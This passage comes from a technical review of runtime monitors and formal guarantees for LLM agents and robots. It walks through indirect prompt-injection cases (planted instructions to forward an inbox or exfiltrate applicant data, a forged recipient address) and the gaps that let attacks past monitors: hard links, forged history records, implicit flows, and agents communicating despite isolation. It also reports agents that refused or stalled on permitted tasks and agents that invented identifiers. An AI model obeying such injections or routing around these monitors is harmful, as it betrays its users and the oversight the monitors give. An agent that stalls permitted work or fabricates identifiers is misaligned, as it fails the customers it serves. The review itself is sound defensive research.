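Speed matters too. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the time a monitor spends on diagnosis may cause the collision it was meant to prevent. If a robot moves at one metre per second and the model takes two seconds to answer, the robot travels two metres before the monitor can intervene. Cao and Bansal's filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, because most of the computation had happened during training.

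### When an alarm is worth acting on

Better detection doesn't always make intervention worthwhile. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of simulated robot arms at many points in each run, then restarted from those points to compare responses. In one set of 66 failed runs, 14 had at least one saved point from which the robot had a reasonable chance of success if it just continued. When the robot could also use a scripted recovery, the number rose to 34. In other tests, the same recovery script made success less likely.

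Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated how many false alarms an operator could tolerate if every alarm stopped the robot and restarted the task. Suppose that one run in ten would fail and that stopping such a run early saves a quarter of what a needless restart wastes. There are nine good runs for each bad one, so a monitor that catches every failure breaks even when it interrupts one good run in 36, or 2.8%. Using losses measured in their simulations, they found that even a perfect failure detector would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%. One monitor with a target false-alarm rate of 5% led to greater losses than having no monitor.

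This calculation includes only time and restarts, and every failure in the simulations was a task the robot did not finish in time. If a failure could injure someone, an operator could accept far more false alarms.

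## Fixed rules for LLM agents and what has been proved about them

When an LLM agent handles email, files and payments, a monitor can read facts directly from the surrounding software, such as an account balance, a list of approved recipients or a log of sent messages. The monitor has no distance or speed to measure, but ordinary program code can enforce any rule that depends only on these facts.

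### What carries over from physical control

Software is in some ways easier to monitor than a machine. A car's monitor has to allow for errors in estimating position from noisy sensors, whereas a bank's record of today's transfers is normally exact. A car also keeps moving when its monitor withholds a command, but if a monitor blocks a transfer, the money stays where it was. The backup action for a transfer is therefore to do nothing, which takes almost no engineering work.

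If doing nothing never breaks the rule, the proof is much easier, because the safe set is the same as the allowed set. The monitor then only has to check that the proposed action doesn't itself break the rule.

Both advantages have exceptions. If a transfer request times out, the software may have no record of whether the money moved. If two agents pay from one account, both may read the day's total before either payment has changed it. Engineers can count doubtful payments as made and handle requests one at a time. Ray also notes that treating a blocked call as having no effect leaves out the delay and the agent's response, which may be to retry.

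LLM agents differ from physical systems in how they cause harm. A car approaches a wall metre by metre, so its monitor can track the remaining distance. An agent can go from a harmless state to an irreversible loss in one call, for example by deleting a database or emailing a file to a stranger. The laws of motion also limit where a car can be a tenth of a second from now, but an agent may follow a calendar query with any call its tools accept, so engineers have to restrict the tools themselves. Harm also often depends on what the data mean. For example, two emails of the same length to the same address may differ only in that one contains a patient's diagnosis.

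*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found that runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but that its guarantees covered only single steps or short horizons. Monitoring can also give guarantees over longer horizons, since a monitor can enforce a rule about a running total for as long as it keeps the total.

### One assistant and three rules

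Ray's imaginary assistant can send emails and transfer money. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day, send anything after the user revokes its access, or email personal data to anyone not on an approved list.

Suppose the daily cap is $500 and a supplier has already received $430. The monitor permits a transfer of $60, which brings the total to $490, and then blocks a transfer of $20. The invariant is that the total is at most $500, and the $10 still available corresponds to the car's remaining distance from the wall. The invariant holds whatever the agent proposes, even if an attacker controls the agent. To enforce it, the monitor needs only the recipient, the amount and the date from a trusted clock.

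The guarantee covers the rule only as written. The agent could still pay a recipient $500 just before midnight and $500 just after, or pay 40 recipients $500 each, for a total of $20,000. The monitor could enforce a second cap, on the combined total of all transfers, in the same way.

The revocation rule needs even less information, because the monitor only has to record whether the user has revoked access and block every message after that. The difficulty is complete mediation, which requires every message to pass through the monitor. If the agent schedules an email before the revocation and the mail server sends it afterwards without checking with the monitor, the rule is broken.

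The private-data rule is the only one of the three that requires a judgment of meaning. The monitor can look up the recipient on the list, but it must also determine whether the message contains personal data. A pattern search would find a card number but miss a sentence about a neighbour who has started chemotherapy. The monitor could avoid this judgment by blocking all email to unlisted recipients. That would be sound, but the assistant could then never answer a new customer.

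### Permissions that cannot grow without approval

Permissions restrict which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files and network addresses a program can reach. Under complete mediation, a forbidden call never takes effect, whatever the agent's reason for making it. But the right permissions depend on the task. An assistant needs permission to send email when the user asks it to write to Alice, but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

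*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to write a list of permitted calls for each task and blocks all other calls by default. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The task in the email is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the LLM proposes adding the tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the LLM narrows the permission so that the agent can post only to that name.

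One of the recent messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The injection may fool both the agent and the LLM that maintains the list. But the list doesn't yet permit sending email, and additions to it need approval. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, compares the old and new lists over all possible calls. If the new list permits only calls that the old one permitted, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the system asks for approval.

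Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can never grow without approval, a property they call monotonic confinement. The proof doesn't show that the initial set was right or that the person approving additions will notice an attack.

They tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues that measures how often agents complete ordinary tasks and how often injections succeed. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a bank, Slack and a travel service. Pairing each task with each attack in the same setting gives 949 cases. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it.

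In this test, the system approved every proposed addition automatically, to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement therefore gave no protection, and the 1.0% mainly measures how well the LLM wrote the lists. The first list without updates reduced the success rate to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so asking a person each time might be practical.

### Labels that follow the data

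A monitor can also enforce a version of the private-data rule by tracking where data came from instead of judging what it means. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FIDES that attaches two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, and the integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source.

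The labels combine by fixed rules. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read anything derived from both. If either document is untrusted, so is the result. Before each call, the monitor checks that everyone who will receive the data may read it. It allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based on trusted data.

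For Ray's assistant, the company could label its customer file as readable only by staff. The monitor would then block any email to a stranger that might derive from that file, without interpreting the text. Someone still has to decide which files contain personal data, but can do so in advance. Personal data in a file that nobody labelled would get past the monitor.

Label tracking is sound because it overestimates where information flows. Nobody can reliably trace which parts of the input an LLM used, so each response inherits the labels of everything in the conversation. If the assistant reads the customer file and then emails a stranger that the shop opens at nine, the monitor blocks the email even though it reveals nothing private. One email from an unknown sender also makes the whole conversation untrusted, and the agent can no longer take consequential actions.

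FIDES reduces this overblocking by storing restricted data in variables. The planning LLM gets only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool. If the user asks it to forward the latest three emails to a colleague, the planner can do so without reading them. If the user wants them summarised first, the planner can pass them to a second LLM, which has no access to tools and returns the summary in another variable.

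The planner may also need an answer about the hidden data before it can choose its next step. FIDES can restrict the second LLM's reply to yes or no, so that an injection can influence the planner by only one bit per reply. A designer may trust such replies, but their influence adds up, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities.

The security proof covers only explicit flows, in which the data itself passes to a tool. An agent's choice of action can also reveal information. If it books an appointment with a cancer clinic only when a test result is positive, anyone who can see the calendar learns the result. The absence of such leaks is a hyperproperty, and Costa and colleagues say enforcing it would essentially mean banning publicly visible actions once the agent has read anything confidential. Schneider's rule against sending after reading a file is such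 a ban.

FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when given suitable policies. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic labelled agent with GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1, when both agents enforced the same kind of policy. With policy checks turned off, none of the agents was secure, including FIDES.

### CaMeL and its successors

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that fixes an agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. A privileged LLM receives only the user's request and writes a short program. A quarantined LLM, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program calls for it. An interpreter runs the program, records the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks security policies before each tool call.

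*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined LLM find Bob's address in them, and sends a message about a meeting to that address. If an attacker posts an instruction to delete all files, nothing happens, because the instruction can't add a step to the program. But if the attacker posts a false address for Bob, the program will run as written and send the message to the attacker. The separate policy check is meant to stop this, and it can block the call because the recipient's address came from an untrusted source.

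According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. But in a rerun on the 16 banking tasks, reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 37.5% with its policies on, about half as many as with them off. With the policies off, some injections succeeded. The paper's own label-tracking system, Randori, completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies on, and let through 2 of 1,296 attacks. These figures come from one small set of tasks, so they don't establish how much CaMeL reduces task completion in general.

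*The LLMbda Calculus* also identifies a gap in CaMeL's protection. When a program fails, CaMeL sends the error message to the privileged LLM, which then writes a new program. The message may depend on untrusted data, but the new attempt starts with no record of this. CaMeL censors the messages to limit the risk, without a formal guarantee.

Another gap appears when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged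 LLM read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

The researchers proved that this weakness is general. If agents can pass tool results to one another in their requests, and any tool returns untrusted data, then protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the system. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the interpreter keeps tool results out of the instructions. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each model:

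| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individually protected agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. The last two rows show that AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to compare defences on the strongest models. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that those models aren't therefore immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model in a large test. The experiments used no data policies, so they test whether an attacker can change the plan but not whether an attacker can change an address within it.

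On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the two strongest. The drop is probably smaller for stronger models because they are better at writing a complete program before seeing any of the data.

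Writing the plan first is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the program must anticipate what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), such programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 tool calls and 4 branches in programs for AgentDojo tasks. An attacker still can't add a branch, but can influence which existing branches the program takes. An LLM's answer decided about 24 of the 40 branches, so fixing the plan rules out much less of what an attacker could cause than it does for a short program.

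When a plan is written in advance, software can also check all of it before the agent acts. CaMeLoT translates the program into a finite-state model and checks every path through it. In one example, an agent that handles security alerts must resolve or escalate each incident ticket before it finishes. This includes a liveness requirement, so by Ray's theorem no gate that checks one action at a time can enforce it soundly and transparently. Because CaMeLoT has the whole program, it can reject a plan that leaves a ticket open on some path and return that path to the LLM to repair. The check assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans. It also proves something only about the plan, so a ticket can still stay open if the ticketing system is down or CaMeL blocks a call halfway through.

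### Proofs about policies and tests of real commands

These systems assume that a tool call's name and arguments reveal what it does. A coding agent that can run any command breaks this assumption, because a command may run a script that reads any file and contacts any server. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) therefore has the monitor run each command in a disposable copy of the file system, record its requests to the operating system, and hold its network traffic at a local relay. If the policy permits the observed effects, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and forwards the traffic. Otherwise, it discards both. Like an edit automaton, the monitor can hold back an action until it has enough information to judge it.

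In one example, an agent uploads a harmless report to an outside site, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then repeats the upload command. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor permits only the first because it recorded the copy and gave the report the inventory's label. A rule applied to each command alone would have to treat both uploads the same way.

Tether translates the recorded effects into 11 abstract actions, such as read, copy and upload. Its policy has 24 rules about these actions and many exceptions, which makes it hard to check by eye. Proofs in the theorem prover Lean show that the policy maintains seven invariants, one of which is that secret data never leave the local network. The proofs use induction, like the proof for the car, and hold for every sequence of abstract actions an agent might attempt, of any length.

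The researchers tested the translation from real effects to abstract actions but did not prove it correct. They generated random chains of file operations and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had an LLM try to evade the monitor. Its success rate started at 40% and fell to zero over three versions as they fixed the gaps it exposed. One gap involved hard links, which give a single file two names, and meant an agent could break the policy even though the policy had been proved correct.

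They then replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. An LLM-based monitor, Claude Code's Auto Mode, caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the harmless runs. The comparison favours Tether because it excludes runs with actions Tether couldn't model, such as background processes or database queries. The researchers also refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs, so Tether may do less well on new runs.

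Of the 74 false blocks, 17 came from overestimated flows. A command that searches every file for a word also opens the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them and restricts what it does next. Most of the others involved unrequested edits to protected files, which a user might want to know about. Even a low false-block rate matters when attacks are rare. If one run in a thousand is an attack, a 4.7% rate means about 47 false blocks for every attack stopped.

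All these guarantees depend on complete mediation, so Tether blocks some channels outright because it can't trace them. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) found in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had communicated. This is evidence that engineers must establish complete mediation rather than assume it.

### Harm that breaks no rule

A monitor of this kind can't determine whether a permitted action is wise. Ray's assistant could pay $60 to a fraudulent supplier without exceeding its cap. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attacker who persuades a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product, because the user asked the agent to buy one of the products. A coding agent allowed to edit a program can add a security flaw to it, and the file access and data flow look the same as those of a useful edit.

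Such cases are common in tests of coding agents. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be understood only by inspecting the content of the agent's work. They suggest adding an LLM-based classifier to judge that content, but Tether's guarantee would then hold only if the classifier was right.

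## Benchmark tests of rule enforcement on LLM agents

A monitor can block every forbidden tool call and still leave an LLM agent unable to finish its work. Researchers therefore measure both rule enforcement and task completion, most often with τ-bench (2024) and its successor τ²-bench. In these benchmarks, an agent serves the customers of an online shop or an airline, and a second LLM plays the customer. The agent receives a written policy, for example on which bookings it may cancel, and succeeds if the company's database ends in the correct state. Some tools don't enforce the policy. The airline's cancellation tool, for example, will cancel any existing booking, so the agent or a monitor has to apply the rules.

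### Triggers, conditions and responses

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets developers write rules that consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. In one rule, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a different action or have an LLM reconsider.

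On a household-robot benchmark with ten categories of dangerous instructions, the unmonitored agent carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category. With hand-written rules, it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule stopped the robot from pouring water onto a laptop by letting it pour liquid only into listed objects, such as houseplants.

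The results were less clear-cut for an agent that writes and runs code. Given 750 risky instructions, it tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Of the 89 that were not flagged, 58 lacked the flaw the instruction had asked for. Excluding those 58, the rules flagged about 91% of the programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

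The researchers wrote AgentSpec's rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of each risk. The tests therefore show that AgentSpec can express and enforce such rules, but not that a developer would think of them beforehand. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases. Its rules caught 87% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. For a robot, o1 turned a vague instruction about unsafe pouring into a ban on all pouring.

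### Enforcing the order of actions

Many customer-service rules concern order, such as requiring an agent to identify a customer before opening the customer's records. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces such rules. When the LLM proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run, translates the record and the rules into logic, and uses a solver to check whether the run can still satisfy the rules. If it can't, the call would complete a bad prefix, and the LLM has to generate something else.

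With open-weight models, Agent-C can regenerate just the part of a call that breaks a rule. Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal the word probabilities this requires, so Agent-C rejects the whole call from GPT-5 or Claude and tries again. If the retries run out, it issues an error message that changes nothing. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the run within the rules.

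The tests of Agent-C covered 165 ordinary τ-bench tasks and 34 new adversarial ones, in which the customer wanted something forbidden, with three runs of each. Across all tasks, Agent-C raised the share of GPT-5's runs that obeyed the policy from 83.7% to 100%, and its success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. Even on the ordinary airline tasks, GPT-5 alone obeyed the policy in 71.3% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the adversarial shop tasks without a monitor, and in none with Agent-C.

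The choice of monitor mattered more for a weaker model. On the ordinary shop tasks, Qwen3-32B succeeded 25.5% of the time with no monitor, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 53.3% with Agent-C. With DynaGuard, an LLM that judges each call against the written policy, success fell to 9.6%. On the airline tasks, the same model did slightly better with AgentSpec than with Agent-C.

The theorem predicts the perfect obedience score, so the gain in task success is more informative. The obedience score also depends on how the policy is translated into logic. For example, the shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the condition that Kamath and colleagues print accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". The condition does not check that the customer owns the card, although the shop's software may.

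### A verified plan to fall back on

When a monitor blocks an action, the agent has to find another way to finish the task, and there may not be one. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the agent's plan before the agent starts. The agent writes the plan as a flowchart of tool calls and conditions. A program verifier then checks that every path obeys the rules, gives each tool valid inputs and never gets stuck. In one example, it rejects a plan that would cancel a booking without checking whether the passenger has already flown. The agent can repair a rejected plan up to eight times.

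During the run, a monitor checks each call against the same rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can look up the remaining steps in the plan. The agent may also depart from the plan if it breaks no rule.

The tests covered 207 tasks and four models, and compared Soteria with four baselines, including AgentSpec and an unmonitored agent. Soteria had no violations, while every baseline broke at least one rule in at least 7% of tasks in every setting. With Claude Opus 4.6, Soteria completed 88.0% of the airline tasks within the rules, compared with 56.0% for the best baseline. On the shop tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%.

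Much of that gain probably came from guidance, since the unmonitored Opus was often too cautious. It made the required change in only 57% of the shop tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it passed the customer to a human. The monitor also helped. When the researchers added the components one at a time for GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, success rose from 44% with an unverified plan to 46% with verification, 50% with reusable sub-plans and 60% with the monitor.

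Most of these figures come from a single attempt at each task. Over five runs with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that chance could explain. He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so the rules may fit these tasks better than they would fit new ones.

Soteria's results were weaker on 43 longer tasks that involved files, documents and command-line work. One rule for these tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A gate can't force an agent to take a later action, but Soteria can reject a plan that omits it, and it checks for unmet obligations at the end. With Soteria, Opus completed 18.6% of the tasks within the rules, up from 11.6% without a monitor. But the share it completed at all, including runs that broke the rules, fell from 30.2% to 18.6%.

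### Four small gates

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a much simpler monitor on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench: four short programs, each of which reads the database and applies one rule before a change takes effect. Without these programs, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong with no tool reporting an error.

With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% in five trials per task. Fifteen further trials per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that test.

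Blocking forbidden changes can raise success because such changes often cause tasks to fail. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. The gate checks the booking itself, not the customer's claims. Agents with the gate handled this task correctly in all 16 runs, while those without it did so in at most one of 16.

Reddy and colleagues also compared the blocked calls with the correct solutions. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly, and produced nearly all the improvement. The baggage gate's code gave consistent answers, but 40 of its 42 blocks were wrong. The gates are also not strictly sound, because the software lets a call through if a gate crashes.

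The benefit disappeared where the tools already refused forbidden calls. On eight shop tasks of this kind, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the drop is explained by a mistake in one gate, which blocked some corrected calls. On the airline tasks, the researchers wrote the gates from the policy and evaluated them on a fixed set of tasks, so they have yet to show that the gates work as well on unseen tasks.

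### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (March 2026) seems to contradict these results. Sah, Sah and colleagues ran 2,970 τ-bench episodes with two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They compared an agent that acted directly with two versions in which the same model also planned each step and verified each proposed action. One verifier used general guidelines, and the other also had the company's policy rules.

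The verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions. But in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without any violation, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

The rate of safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rate. On the airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of tasks with no verifier and 23.3% with the policy verifier, and all of those successes included a violation. GLM-4-9B's safe success on the airline tasks rose from 0.7% to about 5% with a verifier.

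Most violations were invented identifiers. In one shop task, the customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted this. GPT-OSS-20B invented identifiers in 93.7% of its shop episodes. The verifier's printed instructions are to approve every search for a user's identity, which includes searches like this one. The 94% interception rate is for the same model and shop tasks, so the two figures are hard to reconcile unless the interception rate leaves out most invented identifiers.

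Another gap in the design was that the software accepted the agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, which no sound monitor could do. But this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 episodes with a verifier, and counting those episodes as failures barely changed the results.

Recovery was a larger problem. After a block, the agents usually repeated themselves or ran out of turns. Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may recover better. Their results are good evidence against using a small model to check its own actions, but they provide little evidence about monitors that apply exact rules.

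### History that nobody recorded

Even an exact monitor needs a record of what has happened. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed other researchers' recorded runs through MonPoly, a monitor for rules about time and order. Their five general rules require approval before a risky action such as a deletion, a payment or a message to an outsider.

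On recorded GPT-4o runs from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). The monitoring software did not cause the missed attacks or false alarms. On another collection of 483 attacks, MonPoly flagged the same 347 as two other monitors, one of which has a machine-checked proof of correctness.

This happened because the logs contained no approvals or timestamps. With no approvals in the log, every payment breaks the rule that payments need approval. The monitor therefore flagged every action of a risky type, as a keyword search would have done. Without timestamps, a rule such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old" could not be tested.

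In AgentDojo, the user gives one instruction at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so better logging would not help. τ-bench shows that a benchmark can allow later approval, since in 52.5% of its 1,980 recorded runs the customer gave permission before the agent changed the database.

Kekatos and colleagues got better results where the logs contained useful history. In the banking runs, they flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data. This reduced false alarms on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the pattern held when they pooled runs from many models.

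An attacker can also write to the history. When the researchers planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came from the result of a lookup the agent had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the account database could still succeed.

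### Checks on data that has changed

A record can also become wrong just after the monitor reads it. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long et al., 2026) studies this with 16 operations on a real database, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. In one example, an agent reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and decides to publish it. Before it does, someone adds a harmless audit note, or the snapshot fails a new validation. Either change raises the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18.

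The researchers timed each change to land just before the agent's action took effect. A monitor that checked the data and then wrote in a separate step allowed unsafe writes in 45.5% of trials, the same as no check at all. Monitors that checked and wrote in one indivisible step allowed none, but they differed in how much else they blocked:

| What the monitor checks at the moment of writing | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions completed safely, of all trials |
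|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The item's version number has not changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| The conditions for a safe action still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

The last monitor is the most transparent, but someone has to list the conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested it on five hazards missing from the list, and it caught none of them. The version check doesn't need a list, so it is less likely to miss a condition that people forgot, provided the condition is stored with the item, but it also blocks needlessly more often.

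When the monitor compared the database with the version number that the agent had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. Some small models often wrote the wrong number, which sometimes matched the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the software recorded the number as the agent read the data. A monitor should therefore take its facts from the system, not from the agent it is checking.

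### Why the results differ

The customer-service studies can be compared on the airline tasks, although they use different models and slightly different versions of the benchmark:

| Study and model | What checks the call | What the agent gets after a block | Success without and with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues, GPT-5 | A solver | Another attempt at the call | 38.0%, 42.8% |
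| He and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | Program code | A reason and a plan | 52.0%, 88.0% |
| Reddy and colleagues, GPT-4o mini | Program code | A reason | 29.6%, 42.0% |
| Sah and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B | The same LLM | A criticism and up to three attempts | 0.0%, 0.0% |

Success rose in the three studies with exact checkers. An exact checker can still have a wrong rule, as the baggage gate did, but engineers can find and correct the error. An LLM verifier may give a different verdict on the same action if the conversation changes slightly.

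The effect of a block also depends on what the agent can do next. When the right outcome is to leave a booking alone, the block is most of what's needed, but when the customer needs something else, the agent has to find a permitted way to provide it. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a gate blocked the agent repeatedly, and the agent failed all five trials. Soteria's plan is meant for such cases, and it had the largest gain in the table. That gain was with Opus, the strongest model there, so the table doesn't show how much of it came from the plan rather than the model.

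The studies also count success differently. In the first two rows and the last, a task counts as a success only if it was completed without a violation. Reddy et al. used the benchmark's own test, which checks the final database and can miss a violation made earlier in the run. He et al. describe a run that received full credit although the agent had upgraded a booking to business class just to make it cancellable.

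Rates per action can also look much better than rates per task, because a small chance of a miss on each call adds up over many calls. Even if a verifier catches every forbidden call, the agent may still not complete the customer's request.

Agent-C's theorem covers every call in a run of any length, so the review by Dantas and colleagues, which found guarantees only for single steps or short horizons, is too pessimistic about rules on recorded actions. The review's conclusion is more accurate about finishing a task safely. Soteria can verify that a plan never gets stuck, but only if the tools behave as described and the agent follows the plan.

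The review gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow domains, and the claim about the verifier tax rests on one. The review's literature search dates from May 2026, before the Soteria and gate studies appeared. Those two studies add less independent evidence than they might, because both rely heavily on the same 50-task airline benchmark.

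## How reliably a monitor can judge meaning

Ray's imaginary assistant must never email personal data to a stranger. Before software can enforce that rule, somebody has to turn the company's written policy into a formal one. While the assistant works, something also has to judge whether each message contains personal data. Both steps involve interpreting language, and the soundness theorems assume that both are done correctly.

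### Turning a written policy into a formal rule

A parser can confirm that an LLM's translation of a written policy into code is well formed, but not that the code means the same thing as the policy. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured this gap for simple planning problems, such as restacking blocks. Models translated a description of each problem into a formal planning language, and software checked whether the result was equivalent to a correct version. Of the translations by GPT-4o, then a leading model, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that planning software could solve, but only 24.8% described the right problem. The best model with extra training on the task reached 34.2%.

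Dantas and colleagues rely on these figures when they call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, but the figures come from planning problems, not safety policies. The figures also partly reflect a formatting mistake. The models kept adding object types that the problems did not use, and accuracy rose a good deal when Zuo and colleagues ignored these additions.

Newer results are mixed. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, found that GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, correctly translated 26.7% of a sample of Planetarium problems, and 41.7% when the prompt included a worked example. On another benchmark, it got 84.2% right without an example. Translations by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, like the small model's, often passed the automatic checks but matched the correct versions less consistently.

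One of those checks was a second LLM that compared each translation with the original description. Rosa and colleagues reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. Three of the 12 translations it had accepted were wrong, and eight of the 12 it had rejected were faithful.

Access policies are closer to what a monitor enforces. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool that translates such policies from prose into Rego, a language for access rules. Of the policies it accepted, 95.3% compiled. The resulting rules passed 82.2% of positive tests, which check that a rule allows what it should, and 98.9% of negative tests, which check that it refuses what it should. However, a rule that refuses everything would pass every negative test. The tool also writes the tests, so if it mistranslates a sentence, it may produce both a wrong rule and a wrong test that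 the rule passes.

Independent checking is difficult because real policies seldom come with a correct formal version. *AutoCedar* (2026) includes 200 test cases that start from formal specifications instead. Software compiled each specification into a correct policy, and an LLM then rewrote the specification in ordinary language. Each case therefore has a known right answer, which a vaguely worded company policy may not have. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) describes a check that doesn't require a known answer. An LLM translates each formal rule back into English, a separate LLM call checks whether the original sentence states that rule, and a person reviews the doubtful ones.

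In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated all 88 rules of a policy for agents that work with medical records into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Another team had already coded 23 of the 88 by hand. One LLM wrote the Cedar rules. Ordinary software then looked for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no effect, while another LLM judged whether the rules matched the policy's intent.

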